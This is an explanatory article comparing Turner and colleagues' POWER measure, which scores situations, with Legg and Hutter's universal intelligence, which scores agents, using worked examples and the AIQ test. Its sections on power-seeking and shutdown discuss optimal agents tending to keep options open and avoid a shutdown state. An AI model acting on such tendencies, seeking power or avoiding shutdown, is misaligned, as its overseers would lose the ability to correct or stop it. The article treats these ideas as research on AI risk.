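# Averaging over goals to score a situation or to score an agent

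## Two measures that share one description

Artificial intelligence researchers have two well-known measures of the ability to achieve goals, one for power and one for intelligence, and their plain-English definitions are nearly the same. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as "the ability to achieve a wide range of goals". Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, based their definition on what ten expert definitions of human intelligence had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes this sentence and counts it among the definitions closest to a consensus.

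The formulas behind the two sentences are much less alike. Turner and colleagues score a situation, such as having money, which helps with many goals, or being under physical restraint, which hinders most. The score doesn't depend on who has the money. Legg and Hutter score an agent, meaning anything that takes in information and acts, such as a person, a dog or a program. By their measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does very badly because it plays chess and fails at everything else. One score can be high while the other is low, as with a brilliant prisoner or a dull millionaire.

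Arguments about AI risk often need both measures. For example, an argument may assume that future systems will be highly capable, which is a claim about agents, and that resources help with almost any goal, which is a claim about situations. A reader who takes "the ability to achieve many goals" to mean the same thing in both places can confuse the two claims without noticing.

### A world with four states

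Both formulas use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post that accompanies the paper by Turner and colleagues, has a small example that can introduce them. An agent can eat candy, eat a chocolate bar or hug a friend, and it then does whichever it picks forever.

A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment. This world has four: the start, candy, chocolate and hug. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, and the *transitions* give the probability of each next state once the agent has acted. Here nothing is left to chance, so the agent that reaches for the chocolate gets the chocolate. A *policy* is a rule for what to do in every state. Only the start offers a real choice, so this world has three policies that differ in any way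 that matters: go to candy, go to chocolate, go to hug. (A policy may also choose at random.)

A *goal* is a reward function, which gives each state a number for how good it is. For example, a goal might give candy 0.2, chocolate 0.9, hug 0.5 and the start 0. A goal in this sense is a standard for scoring behaviour, and it implies nothing about what a trained system wants or represents internally. Turner later stressed this point in a May 2023 note at the top of the blog post, calling the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

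Rewards arrive over time, so something has to settle how much later ones count. Legg and Hutter illustrate the problem with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 in every round. The other spends 80 rounds exploring, at an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 in every round. After 100 rounds the totals are about 90 and 36. After 1,000 they are about 900 and 936, and the explorer has moved ahead. The usual device is a *discount rate*, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ at 0.95, a reward of 0.7 is worth about 0.42 if it lies ten steps off, and about 0.004 if it lies a hundred steps off. A γ close to 1 therefore means patience. (Economists use "discount rate" the other way round, with a high rate meaning impatience.)

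The *achieved value* of a policy is the discounted total of reward that it can expect to collect for a given goal, starting from a given state. Set γ to 0.9 and let the agent leave the start for a state with reward r. It collects r at every later step, and the total is

0.9r + 0.81r + 0.729r + … = 9r.

Going to candy therefore achieves 1.8, hug 4.5 and chocolate 8.1. The *optimal value* is the highest value any policy could achieve for that goal from that state, which here is 8.1. Each value is 9 times the reward per step, a factor that comes only from the discount rate. The examples below divide by 9 and use the per-step figures of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9.

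When chance is involved, the optimal value is the highest expected reward. In a game that Legg and Hutter describe, a player guesses how many heads two fair coins will show and wins a dollar for a correct guess. Guessing "one" wins half the time, so it is worth 50 cents a round. Guessing "none" or "two" is worth 25 cents. The optimal value is therefore 50 cents, even though someone who guesses "two" will sometimes win more.

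### Where the goal sits

*Bellman operator convergence enhancements in reinforcement learning algorithms* (2025) gives a standard definition of a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, transitions, a reward function and a discount rate. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Turner and colleagues leave out the reward function, which lets them consider many goals in the same environment.

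Legg and Hutter treat the reward as part of the environment because they want to be able to test anything, and most things one might test cannot understand instructions. Nobody can tell a dog which trick to perform, for example, but a well-timed treat can teach it. The environment therefore gives the agent a reward along with each observation. Legg and Hutter would count the candy world with three different reward functions as three environments, whereas Turner and colleagues would count it as one world with three goals. This explains much of the difference in wording between "a wide range of goals" and "goals in a wide range of environments", but not all of it, since Legg and Hutter also vary how the world responds to actions.

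Turner and colleagues fix a goal and then find the best policy for it, so the policy can change with the goal. Legg and Hutter's agent is a single rule, the same in every environment, that maps the whole history of observations, rewards and actions to the next action. It therefore has to learn which actions bring reward. This is a severe handicap in the candy world, where the first choice is permanent. Unless the opening observation reveals the goal, the agent must make that choice before it has received any reward to learn from.

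### Averaging needs weights

One goal is a poor test of either a situation or an agent. Suppose a second goal gives candy 0.8, chocolate 0.1 and hug 0.3. An agent that always goes to chocolate earns 0.9 under the first goal and 0.1 under the second, which averages 0.5 if the two goals count equally. Making the best choice for each goal earns 0.9 and 0.8, which averages 0.85. If the first goal counts nine times as much as the second, the always-chocolate average rises to 0.82 and the best-choice average to 0.89. The gap between them shrinks from 0.35 to 0.07, although the room, the agent and the goals have not changed.

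Those weights are the *goal distribution*, and any average over goals needs one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that power scores depend heavily on it. If all the weight goes to a goal that rewards only being in a certain dead end, that dead end gets the highest power score of any state. In part of their paper, they look for comparisons that hold under most ways of reshuffling the rewards among states.

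Equal weights seem like the fair default, and they are possible in some cases. If the number of states is finite and rewards run from 0 to 1, drawing every state's reward from a uniform distribution over that range treats all the states alike. Legg and Hutter can't use equal weights because they want to include every environment that a computer could simulate, and there are infinitely many. If all the environments had the same positive weight, however small, the weights would add up to infinity, and if they all had zero weight, the total would be zero. Some environments must therefore count for more than others. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones, and measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the environment. They appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence.

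*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a ground for the weights. A more technical objection concerns the reference machine, the idealised computer on which program length is measured. According to *What the F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?* (2025), a suitable choice of machine can make any software agent come out as optimal. Legg and Hutter anticipated this objection and argued that changing the machine alters program lengths by at most a fixed number of bits, which is small for reasonable machines. These claims can both be true, because every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a ten-bit shift changes it about a thousandfold, and the mathematics doesn't determine which machines are reasonable.

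Anyone who computes such a score should report the weights along with it. Without them, the 0.85 in the example above could not be compared with any other score.

### What the best of n options is worth

If an agent can reach n final states, each with a reward drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and it picks the best one, its average reward is n/(n+1). Many worked examples with these measures use this result.

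To see why, call the best reward M and choose any number x between 0 and 1. A single reward falls at or below x with probability x. The best of n falls at or below x only if all of them do, and since they are independent, that has probability xⁿ. M therefore exceeds x with probability 1 − xⁿ. For a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, the average equals the area under the curve of that probability as x runs from 0 to 1, so

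average of M = ∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = 1 − 1/(n+1) = n/(n+1).

If we drop n points at random on a line of length 1, they cut it into n+1 pieces, which by symmetry have the same average length, 1/(n+1). The highest point is one piece below the top, so its average distance from the top is 1/(n+1).

A state with one way forward is thus worth 1/2, a state with two is worth 2/3, and the start of the candy world, with three, is worth 3/4. Each further option adds less than the last: the second adds 1/6, the third 1/12, and the tenth only 1/110. An agent with ten options therefore scores 10/11, not far below the 1000/1001 of an agent with a thousand.

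The fact is easy to misapply because it depends on all of its conditions. If candy and chocolate always carried the same reward, they would count as one option and the start would be worth 2/3. The figures would also change if high rewards were more common than low ones. For example, if a reward falls at or below x with probability x², one option is worth 2/3 and three are worth 6/7. More options still never lower the value, but the size of the benefit depends on the distribution as much as on the world.

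The remaining condition is that the agent picks the best option for each goal. An agent that eats candy whatever the goal averages 1/2, and adding a hundred more options would not change that. An agent that has not noticed it could get a hug, but picks the better of the other two options, averages 2/3. Both averages are below 3/4, the start state's value in Turner and colleagues' sense.

### Three scores

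A third kind of number scores a particular agent in a particular situation. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, want AI systems to protect and extend what people are able to do. They too start from power as the ability to attain a wide range of possible goals, but the people in their model act partly from habit, make errors, and hold fixed beliefs about what others will do. Heitzig and Potham therefore estimate the probability that a person acting this way, rather than with perfect play, would reach each goal, and then combine the results across goals. Their final figure is on a logarithmic scale and is not a plain average, but it is still a number of the third kind because it depends on both the person's abilities and the circumstances.

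The names in the table below are this reference's own. Turner and colleagues call their version of the *situation score* POWER, and they adjust it for the discount rate and for reward in the current state. Legg and Hutter call their *agent score* universal intelligence. The *joint score* also needs a *goal-to-policy rule*, which states the policy an agent would follow for each goal it might have. For the agent that overlooks the hug, the rule is "go to candy or chocolate, whichever has the higher reward".

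| Score | Held fixed | Averaged over | Maximised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation score | The state, along with the world's transitions and the discount rate | Goals | The policy, separately for each goal |
| Agent score | The agent, as one rule from histories to actions | Environments, each with its goal built in | Nothing |
| Joint score | The state and the agent's goal-to-policy rule, along with the transitions and the discount rate | Goals | Nothing |

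## Scoring a situation by the best that could be done from it

A situation score takes four steps to compute.

1. Fix the dynamics: the states, the actions available in each, the transitions and the discount rate γ.
2. Choose a goal distribution.
3. For each goal, find the optimal value from the state in question.
4. Average those optimal values, weighting each goal by its probability.

The result is the state's *average optimal value*. If V(s, R) stands for the optimal value of goal R starting from state s, and E for the average over goals, then

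average optimal value of s = E[V(s, R)].

In the candy world, suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The agent immediately collects the starting state's reward, which averages 1/2. At every later step it collects the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, and these steps have a combined weight of 9. The average optimal value is therefore 1/2 + 9 × 3/4 = 7.25.

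Larger worlds rarely have such a simple formula, so researchers usually draw goals at random, solve each one with a standard algorithm and average the results. If the figure for each goal lies between 0 and 1, as it does after the corrections below, a sample of 10,000 goals gives a standard error of at most 0.005. Turner and colleagues point to code that does the calculation for small deterministic worlds.

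### From average optimal value to POWER

The figure of 7.25 is awkward because half a point of it is the reward of the start itself, which the agent gets whatever it does next, and the rest depends heavily on γ. The average optimal value is 74.75 at γ = 0.99 and 749.75 at γ = 0.999, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1, even though the agent's three options stay the same.

Turner and colleagues correct for both problems in their definition of POWER:

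POWER(s, γ) = (1−γ)/γ × E[V(s, R) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s), the reward of the current state, leaves only what the agent can still influence. Future steps carry weights of γ, γ², γ³ and so on, which sum to γ/(1−γ), so multiplying by (1−γ)/γ turns the total into a weighted average reward per future step. For the start of the candy world, this gives (7.25 − 0.5)/9 = 0.75, and the result is the same at every other discount rate. The formula doesn't work when γ is 0 or 1, so POWER is then the limit that the formula approaches.

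The subtraction can change the order of states only if their average rewards differ. Suppose that every goal gives a luxurious waiting room a reward of 1 and a bare one a reward of 0. The luxurious room has one exit and the bare room has three. Each exit leads to a different place where the agent stays for good, with a reward drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. If γ is 1/2, the future steps have a combined weight of 1, so the average optimal value is 1.5 for the luxurious room and 0.75 for the bare one. After the subtraction, the luxurious room has a POWER of 0.5 and the bare room has a POWER of 0.75, so their order is reversed.

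### Three states compared

Turner and colleagues' example has a shutdown state and two rooms. Once the agent enters the shutdown state, it can never leave. The right-hand room contains two states, and the agent can stay in either or move between them. The left-hand room also contains two states, but the agent can stay only in the lower one. If it goes to the upper state, it has to return to the lower one at the next step. Rewards are again independent and uniform.

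After shutdown there is only one possible future, so POWER is 1/2. In the right-hand room the agent moves to the better of two states and stays there, so POWER is 2/3 at any discount rate.

The left-hand room takes a little more work. Let the agent begin in the lower state, with reward a, and let the upper state have reward b. If a is higher, the agent stays put and collects a at every step. If b is higher, it collects b, a, b, a and so on. In both cases it gets the larger of the two rewards at the first, third and fifth steps, and a at the steps between. The weighted average per step is therefore (max(a, b) + γa)/(1+γ). Since the larger of two uniform rewards averages 2/3, and a on its own averages 1/2,

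POWER = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ).

| State | γ near 0 | γ = 1/2 | γ near 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Left-hand room, lower state | 0.667 | 0.611 | 0.583 |
| Right-hand room, either state | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |

A very impatient agent cares only about the next step, and both rooms offer two options for that step. As the agent becomes more patient, the forced return in the left-hand room starts to matter.

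Counting the states within reach would miss this. Turner and colleagues compare their measure with an older one called *empowerment*, which in a world without chance amounts to the logarithm of the number of states an agent can reach in a chosen number of steps. From the lower state on the left, the agent can reach two states whatever number of steps is chosen, the same as on the right, so empowerment ranks the two states equally. Someone also has to choose the number of steps, and Turner and colleagues give a case in which the result depends on whether that number is odd or even.

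### Patience and delay

More options can be worth less if they come later. In another comparison by Turner and colleagues, one state offers a choice of three final states after a one-step wait, and another offers two immediately. The first has POWER of 1/2 + γ/4 and the second has 2/3. They are equal when γ is 2/3. Below that value the two-option state has more POWER, and above it the three-option state does. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives the example of two roommates, one of whom chooses today's ice cream shop while the other chooses where they will both live next year. Which of them has gained more power depends on how much the future counts.

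The general rule for waiting is simple. If the agent must pass through ℓ steps with no choice before it reaches a state with POWER P, its POWER at the beginning is

(1 − γ^ℓ) × average reward + γ^ℓ × P.

A wait of ten steps reduces a POWER of 3/4 to about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, but only to about 0.73 when γ is 0.99.

Other results in the paper can be used to check a calculation. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, POWER is never below the average reward, and it equals the average reward exactly when the state has only one possible future. POWER is highest when the agent can reach every state in one step and stay there, and with uniform rewards and n states this maximum is n/(n+1). If two states can each reach the other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ)/γ, which is about 0.05 when γ is 0.95 and 0.01 when γ is 0.99. So when a patient agent's POWER changes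 a lot, the agent has done something it cannot quickly undo.

### What the ranking depends on

Because the ranking of states depends on the goal distribution, Turner and colleagues take an arbitrary one with bounded rewards, list every version of it that comes from permuting which states get which rewards, and prove that if one state offers a copy of all the options of another, at least as many versions give it more POWER as give it less. This is a count of versions, and some of them may be far likelier than others to describe real goals. (*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) looks for a more general treatment, in abstract decision theory.)

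The score also depends on how finely one divides the world into states. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and it does only harmless things there, like counting sheep. If Dreamland has 99 states with independent uniform rewards, its POWER is 0.99. If the 99 states all have the same reward as each other under every goal, its POWER is 1/2, the same as for shutdown.

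The same problem came up when Turner appeared on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research. The host, Daniel Filan, asked about two versions of the video game Pac-Man. In one, the final screen shows the score, so there are many possible final screens, and most goals favour staying alive to reach them. In the other, every game ends on the same screen. Turner agreed that in this second version, agents that care only about their long-run average reward need not have a general tendency to stay alive. Someone has to decide which differences between states a goal could depend on, and with independent rewards, they do so by choosing the list of states. This is why survival can depend on whether the screen shows the score, strange as that seems.

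### Why the agent disappears

The POWER of a state does not depend on which agent is in it. POWER averages the optimal value over goals, and the optimal value is the maximum over all policies, regardless of which policy the agent would follow. A novice and a grandmaster in the same chess position, against an opponent who replies in the same way, therefore have the same POWER. The maximum also covers policies that an agent could find only by luck, such as buying the winning lottery ticket.

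The score still depends on which actions are available and what effects they have, so bodies and tools are part of the situation. For example, a person who wants to reach a random point on Earth as quickly as possible should probably begin by driving to the nearest airport. As *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* points out, that advice fails for someone who has a private jet that can fly anywhere. The jet changes what the person can do from the same spot, so it changes the dynamics and the score. Similarly, money is useful in a society that accepts it but would do little for someone living alone near Alpha Centauri.

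Scoring a situation without considering who is in it is useful when nobody knows who will act, or for what purpose. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that receives a series of tasks from a known distribution, with as much free time as it needs between them. If the agent can get from any state to any other, it should use the free time to move to the state with the highest average optimal value and wait there for the next task.

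Actions can be compared in the same way. Turner and colleagues define one action as seeking POWER compared with another if the expected POWER afterwards is higher. A single plan can include both gains and losses of POWER. In one of the blog post's examples, a clown steals millions of dollars from organised crime and then burns the money. The clown sought POWER by stealing the money and gave up POWER by burning it, so there is no need to decide whether the clown was "power-seeking" overall.

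One can compute the score before and after an intervention that changes the world's rules. For example, making it possible to stay in the upper state of the left-hand room would raise the POWER of the lower state from 0.611 to 0.667 at γ = 1/2, regardless of which agent was in the room.

Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, uses a related idea to limit the side effects of AI systems. His method, attainable utility preservation, rewards an agent for its task but penalises it for changing its ability to achieve a range of other goals. A factory robot that spills paint makes many goals harder to achieve, including some its designers never thought to specify. In the original version, the penalty for an action is the average size of the change across the other goals, compared with doing nothing. Unlike the change in POWER, this penalty doesn't let gains cancel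 losses. If an action raises the optimal value of one goal by 0.3 and lowers that of another by 0.3, the average optimal value stays the same, but the penalty is 0.3. This makes sense for limiting side effects, because the designers may care about the goal that became harder to achieve.

### More power can be a detour

An action can lead to a state with more POWER than the alternative and still be optimal for only a minority of goals. Turner and colleagues give an example in their Appendix B, with rewards uniformly distributed and γ approaching 1. One action leads to a state with POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with POWER of 2/3, but the first is optimal for only a third of goals.

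Turner explained the intuition on AXRP with a teleporter that can reach every place on Earth except one. Spending a moment to upgrade it would add the last place, and so a little power. But most people want to go somewhere else, so they should go there without upgrading.

A small example can reproduce the paper's figures. A traveller at a fork can go to a hilltop or a village. The hilltop leads to the village, and the village leads to a lake, but there is no way back. The traveller can stay at any of the three places for as long as they like. From the hilltop, they can still end up at any of the three, so the hilltop's POWER approaches 3/4. From the village, they can end up at only two, so the village's POWER approaches 2/3.

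A traveller who already knows the goal should go to the hilltop if it has the highest reward of the three places. If the village or the lake has the highest reward, they should go straight to the village, because the hilltop would only delay them. Each place is equally likely to be the best, so going to the hilltop is optimal for a third of goals and going to the village for two thirds.

The two results differ because POWER takes account of how much reward is gained or lost. For the goals that favour the village or the lake, going by way of the hilltop adds one step's delay, which hardly affects the average over a very long future. For the goals that favour the hilltop, going to the village means getting the second-best reward permanently. The average gap between the best and second best of three uniform rewards is 1/4, by the same argument about points on a line that gave n/(n+1). An average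 loss of 1/4 on a third of goals comes to 1/12, the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median.

So the right choice at the fork depends on whether the traveller already knows the goal. A very patient traveller who will learn the goal only after the first move should go to the hilltop, while one who already knows it should usually go to the village. POWER suits the first case. Predicting what an optimal agent with its own goal will do requires separately calculating the share of goals for which each action is optimal.

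The two calculations can differ even more when the rewards are not uniform. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* gives a counterexample in which high rewards are more common than low ones. At one discount rate, about 91% of goals favour moving to a state with no further choices over a state that still has a choice left.

POWER and the share of goals for which a move is best agree more often when the options do not overlap. The hilltop was a detour because the village's two outcomes were also available from it. Suppose instead that an agent can either eat candy forever or wait one step and then choose between chocolate and a hug. Neither branch leads to the other's outcomes. As γ approaches 1, waiting leads to a state with POWER of 2/3, compared with 1/2 for candy, and waiting is also the best move for two thirds of goals.

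## Scoring an agent by what it attains

POWER does not depend on the agent because it uses the best policy for each goal. An agent score measures how well the same agent does across the goals.

1. Fix the agent, as one rule that gives its next action after any history.
2. Draw an environment at random, with some environments more likely than others.
3. Let the agent act in it.
4. Add up the reward it collects.
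5. Repeat with fresh environments and average the totals.

Suppose the player in the coin-guessing game from earlier may face two fair coins, two coins that always land heads, or two that always land tails. The player isn't told which pair is in use but sees the coins after each guess. The fair pair has a weight of 1/2, and the other two pairs have 1/4 each. A correct guess earns 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on, so a perfect record totals 1.

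| Player | Fair coins | Always heads | Always tails | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses "one" | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Guesses at random | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.333 |
| Always guesses "two" | 0.25 | 1 | 0 | 0.375 |
| Starts with "one", then repeats the last result | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.469 |

Guessing "one" every time is the best possible policy for fair coins, but it scores lower than random guessing. The last player scores highest because it learns from the coins, although each specialist does better at its own game.

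### The formula

Legg and Hutter apply this procedure to every environment that a computer could simulate. Write π for the agent, μ for an environment, and V(π, μ) for the total reward that π can expect to collect in μ. The *universal intelligence* of π is then

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments whose total reward can never exceed 1.

An environment is computable if a program can calculate the probability of each outcome, even if it can't predict which one will occur. The coin game qualifies because a fair coin has known odds. Legg and Hutter exclude uncomputable environments because nobody could run a test in one.

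The limit on total reward replaces the discount rate. With γ at 0.95, an agent has little reason to plan more than about 20 steps ahead, and whatever horizon one picks, some task needs a longer one. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess. Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition of intelligence to depend on somebody's choice of γ, so they let each environment give reward on any schedule, as long as the total is at most 1. The halving rewards in the coin game are one such schedule.

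K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of the environment μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on the reference machine. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a typical random string of the same length has no description much shorter than itself. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity.

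On the kind of machine that Legg and Hutter use, these weights add up to no more than 1, so the score lies between 0 and 1. Because the sum is finite, some finite list of environments carries all but a millionth of the weight, and the infinitely many others can hardly affect the score. No general method can compute K. One can find a short program for an environment but cannot always prove that no shorter one exists.

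Giving simple environments more weight is supposed to reward sensible guessing. Most people would continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. But a fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and gives 58 next. An agent that predicts 58 will be right only in environments that need a longer description and so count for less.

In another example from Legg and Hutter, a questioner lays out twenty $10 notes, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note any sensible player says yes, and in this game the questioner then shoots them. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. The sensible player does worse in this game but better in the simpler one where yes always wins the note, and the simpler game has more weight.

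A complex environment is not necessarily hard. An environment with an intricate structure would have little weight, but it could give every agent the full reward whatever the agent did.

### What goes into an environment

An environment here consists of the world's dynamics, the agent's starting position and the goal. Chess from the opening position and chess from a lost endgame are different environments. So are the candy world entered at the start and the candy world entered at the chocolate, where the agent has no choices left.

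Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, conceded that putting the goal into the environment is a simplification. They thought the most accurate picture would have a separate goal system that rewards the agent according to the state of the world, but the simpler setup was sufficient for their purposes. They could not put the goal under the agent's control, because the perfect agent would then award itself the maximum reward.

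An agent that has to learn its goal from rewards loses some reward even when, unlike in the candy world, no choice is permanent. For example, one environment might have two buttons, marked 0 and 1, and give a reward equal to the number pressed, while its mirror image gives 1 for pressing 0 and 0 for pressing 1. If the two have equal weight and look the same at the start, no agent can average more than 1/2 on its first press across the pair. After that press, it knows which environment it is in. An agent that knew its goal from the start could get 1 on its first press in both.

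A low score can therefore mean that an agent was bad at the tasks or that it was slow to discover what they were. Legg and Hutter mention that the two are hard to separate in tests on animals. The problem could matter a lot for a system that follows written instructions well but learns poorly from rewards. Some computable environments begin with instructions in English, but English takes many bits to describe, so these environments would have very little weight on a simple reference machine.

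The formula does not score an agent in a particular situation. A starting position affects one term of the sum, which is added to all the others. Alexander, Du and colleagues (2023) prove in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* that, under mild conditions, any such weighted score equals the agent's performance in one large environment, up to a constant factor. This environment is like a lottery that secretly picks a world and puts the agent in it. Universal intelligence measures how well the agent does in the lottery, so it can't be used to work out how the same agent would do in prison or with a million dollars.

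### From random guessing to AIXI

Legg and Hutter test their definition by ranking some imaginary agents and checking whether the order looks right.

An agent that acts at random usually scores lowest, apart from agents that are trying to fail. Its score is above zero because some environments give high rewards whatever the agent does, but it misses every pattern, even the simplest. In the coin game, though, the random player outscored the specialist in fair coins, which wasn't trying to fail. Deep Blue also ranks low, because chess takes many bits to describe and success there has only a tiny weight.

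The next agent is a simple learner called "basic". It keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record of immediate reward, and otherwise it acts at random. It scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple regularities in many environments.

The basic agent fails when the right action depends on its previous action. One of the test environments gives a reward whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent that alternates between "up" and "down" gets every reward, but the basic agent can't discover this because its table has no entry for its own last action. A second learner, "2back", keeps statistics on the last two rounds and finds the pattern.

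Both of these learners maximize only the next reward, so they do badly in an environment modeled on a playground slide. In round k, the agent gets 2^(−k−4) for resting at the bottom, nothing for climbing, and 2^(−k) for sliding down, which it does in the round after a climb. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting twice, but these learners stay at the bottom except when they climb by accident. A third learner, "2forward", adds up its estimates of the next two rewards, so it climbs.

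The argument for this order is informal. Each learner can pick up any regularity that the one before it could, so Legg and Hutter expect it to do better in general. But a larger table takes longer to fill, and the learner can miss large payments in the meantime. If payments halve every round, as in the coin game, the first two rounds account for three quarters of the total. The more sophisticated learner probably does score higher, but this depends on how much weight falls on environments that give it time to learn.

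Legg and Hutter don't say how humans would score on their measure. People should do well in very simple environments. But much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from the human senses, and its advantages may not carry over to arbitrary streams of symbols.

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined some years earlier, has the highest score. At each step it considers every computable environment that could have produced its history so far. It gives each environment a probability based on how simple the environment is and how well it predicted that history. AIXI then works out all the ways the future could go and takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will keep choosing in the same way.

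In the coin game, which has only three environments, the version of AIXI guesses "two" in the first round. It keeps guessing "two" as long as every toss has shown two heads, and guesses "zero" as long as every toss has shown none. After any other sequence the coins must be fair, so it guesses "one" from then on. It scores about 0.545, the most that any single rule can achieve with these weights. A player who knew from the start which coins were in use would average 0.75.

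AIXI has the highest universal intelligence by construction. Hutter had used the equations behind AIXI to define an ordering of agents, and Legg and Hutter derived their measure from that ordering, so AIXI's top rank is not independent evidence that the measure is good. AIXI is also impossible to build, because it needs K, and its calculations would take far too long even if K were available.

The measure doesn't penalise an agent for using a lot of computation. Legg and Hutter defend this by imagining a rat with human-level abilities. We wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Slow learning does lower an agent's score, since the agent can't recover the rewards it missed.

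*From AGI to ASI* (2026) draws inspiration from the scale for its rough levels of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, with AIXI as the theoretical limit. It doesn't try to set the score at which either begins.

### A version that runs on a computer

*An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) turned the definition into a test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). To avoid computing K, Legg and Veness generated programs at random, symbol by symbol, until an end marker came up. Short programs are more likely to arise this way, so a plain average over the sample already has the right kind of weighting. Every program for an environment contributes to its weight, not just the shortest. An earlier test of sequence completion, the C-test, did search for shortest programs, and its designers had to run more than two trillion programs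 to establish the complexity of one with 15 symbols.

The programs were in BF, a language with eight instructions. Legg and Veness added a ninth, which writes a random symbol. In each round the computer put the agent's action on an input tape and ran the program. The first symbol of output became the reward, on a scale from −100 to +100, and the next became the observation. Legg and Veness threw out programs that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a round, and those that never read input or never wrote output. They also reversed the sign of all the rewards in a random half of cases, so that an agent acting at random would score zero on average.

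These choices depart from the definition by allowing negative rewards, fixing the length of each trial, and counting every round equally. Legg and Veness tried ordinary discounting but found it wasteful for studying long learning periods, because it gives the least weight to the rounds in which the agent has learned the most.

They tested six agents:

- Random, which ignores everything.
- Freq, which tracks the average reward for each action and ignores its observations.
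- Q(0), a basic form of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each action after each observation.
- Q(λ), which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
- HLQ(λ), which adjusts its own learning rate.
- MC-AIXI, a practical approximation to AIXI that learns a limited model of the world and simulates possible futures at random.

In trials of 100,000 rounds, their scores rose in the order of this list. Random scored zero, and Legg and Veness plotted the other five on a chart whose scale runs from 35 to 60. Each score except MC-AIXI's came from 10,000 sampled programs. In shorter trials all the learners did worse and MC-AIXI dropped in the ranking, apparently because its more complex model takes longer to learn. The informal ranking did not account for this drawback of sophistication. Giving MC-AIXI more simulations consistently raised its score, while letting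 its model look further back seemed to stop helping beyond a depth of eight.

Anyone comparing two agents in this way can run both on the same sample of programs and estimate the difference between their scores directly, as Legg and Veness did, so that neither agent benefits from an easier sample.

### Replications and successors

Vadinský (2018, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*) repeated the experiments. The figures are in his earlier slides (2016, *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*). Freq and the three Q-learning agents all scored within 1.4 points of their original results at every trial length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before in trials of 1,000 rounds and 4.3 points lower in trials of 100,000, perhaps because the original settings were unknown.

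MC-AIXI's AIQ depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský ran it in 840 configurations, and in the longest trials the averages for groups of similar configurations ranged from about 27 to about 52, a spread as wide as the whole range of the original chart. Versions that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8 and the rest averaged 49.5, much as the playground slide would suggest. So it is risky to quote an AIQ for MC-AIXI without giving the configuration.

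It is also unclear how high a score an agent could achieve. In some of the sampled programs, the reward depends purely on chance, so no agent can do well. Vadinský listed the gap between the theoretical and achievable maximum scores among the problems in interpreting the test. Without knowing the achievable maximum, we can tell that an agent scoring 50 did better than one scoring 40, but not how much either could improve.

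*Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) later used AIQ to compare Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods, which train neural networks to choose actions. All of them reached similar maximum scores given enough training but differed widely when training was short, so the scores of these agents depend on the length of training as well as the algorithm.

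In *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), Hernández-Orallo, who helped create the original C-test, presents the newest related test. Its reference machine is a language model, and its "programs" are prompts in ordinary language. A prompt takes fewer bits if the model assigns its wording a higher probability, and running it for longer adds to the difficulty. Hernández-Orallo gave the test to twelve language models. It asks them to continue sequences, so unlike AIQ, it doesn't test whether an agent can explore a world by acting in it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a test of the same name that uses interactive environments and averages scores across them with equal weights, without considering program length.

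### The choice of reference machine

All of these scores depend on the machine that determines which programs are short. In the coin game, suppose a different machine gave the fair coins a weight of 0.9 and the other two pairs 0.05 each. The player who always guesses "one" would move from last place in the table to first, scoring 0.450 against 0.444 for the player who repeats the last result.

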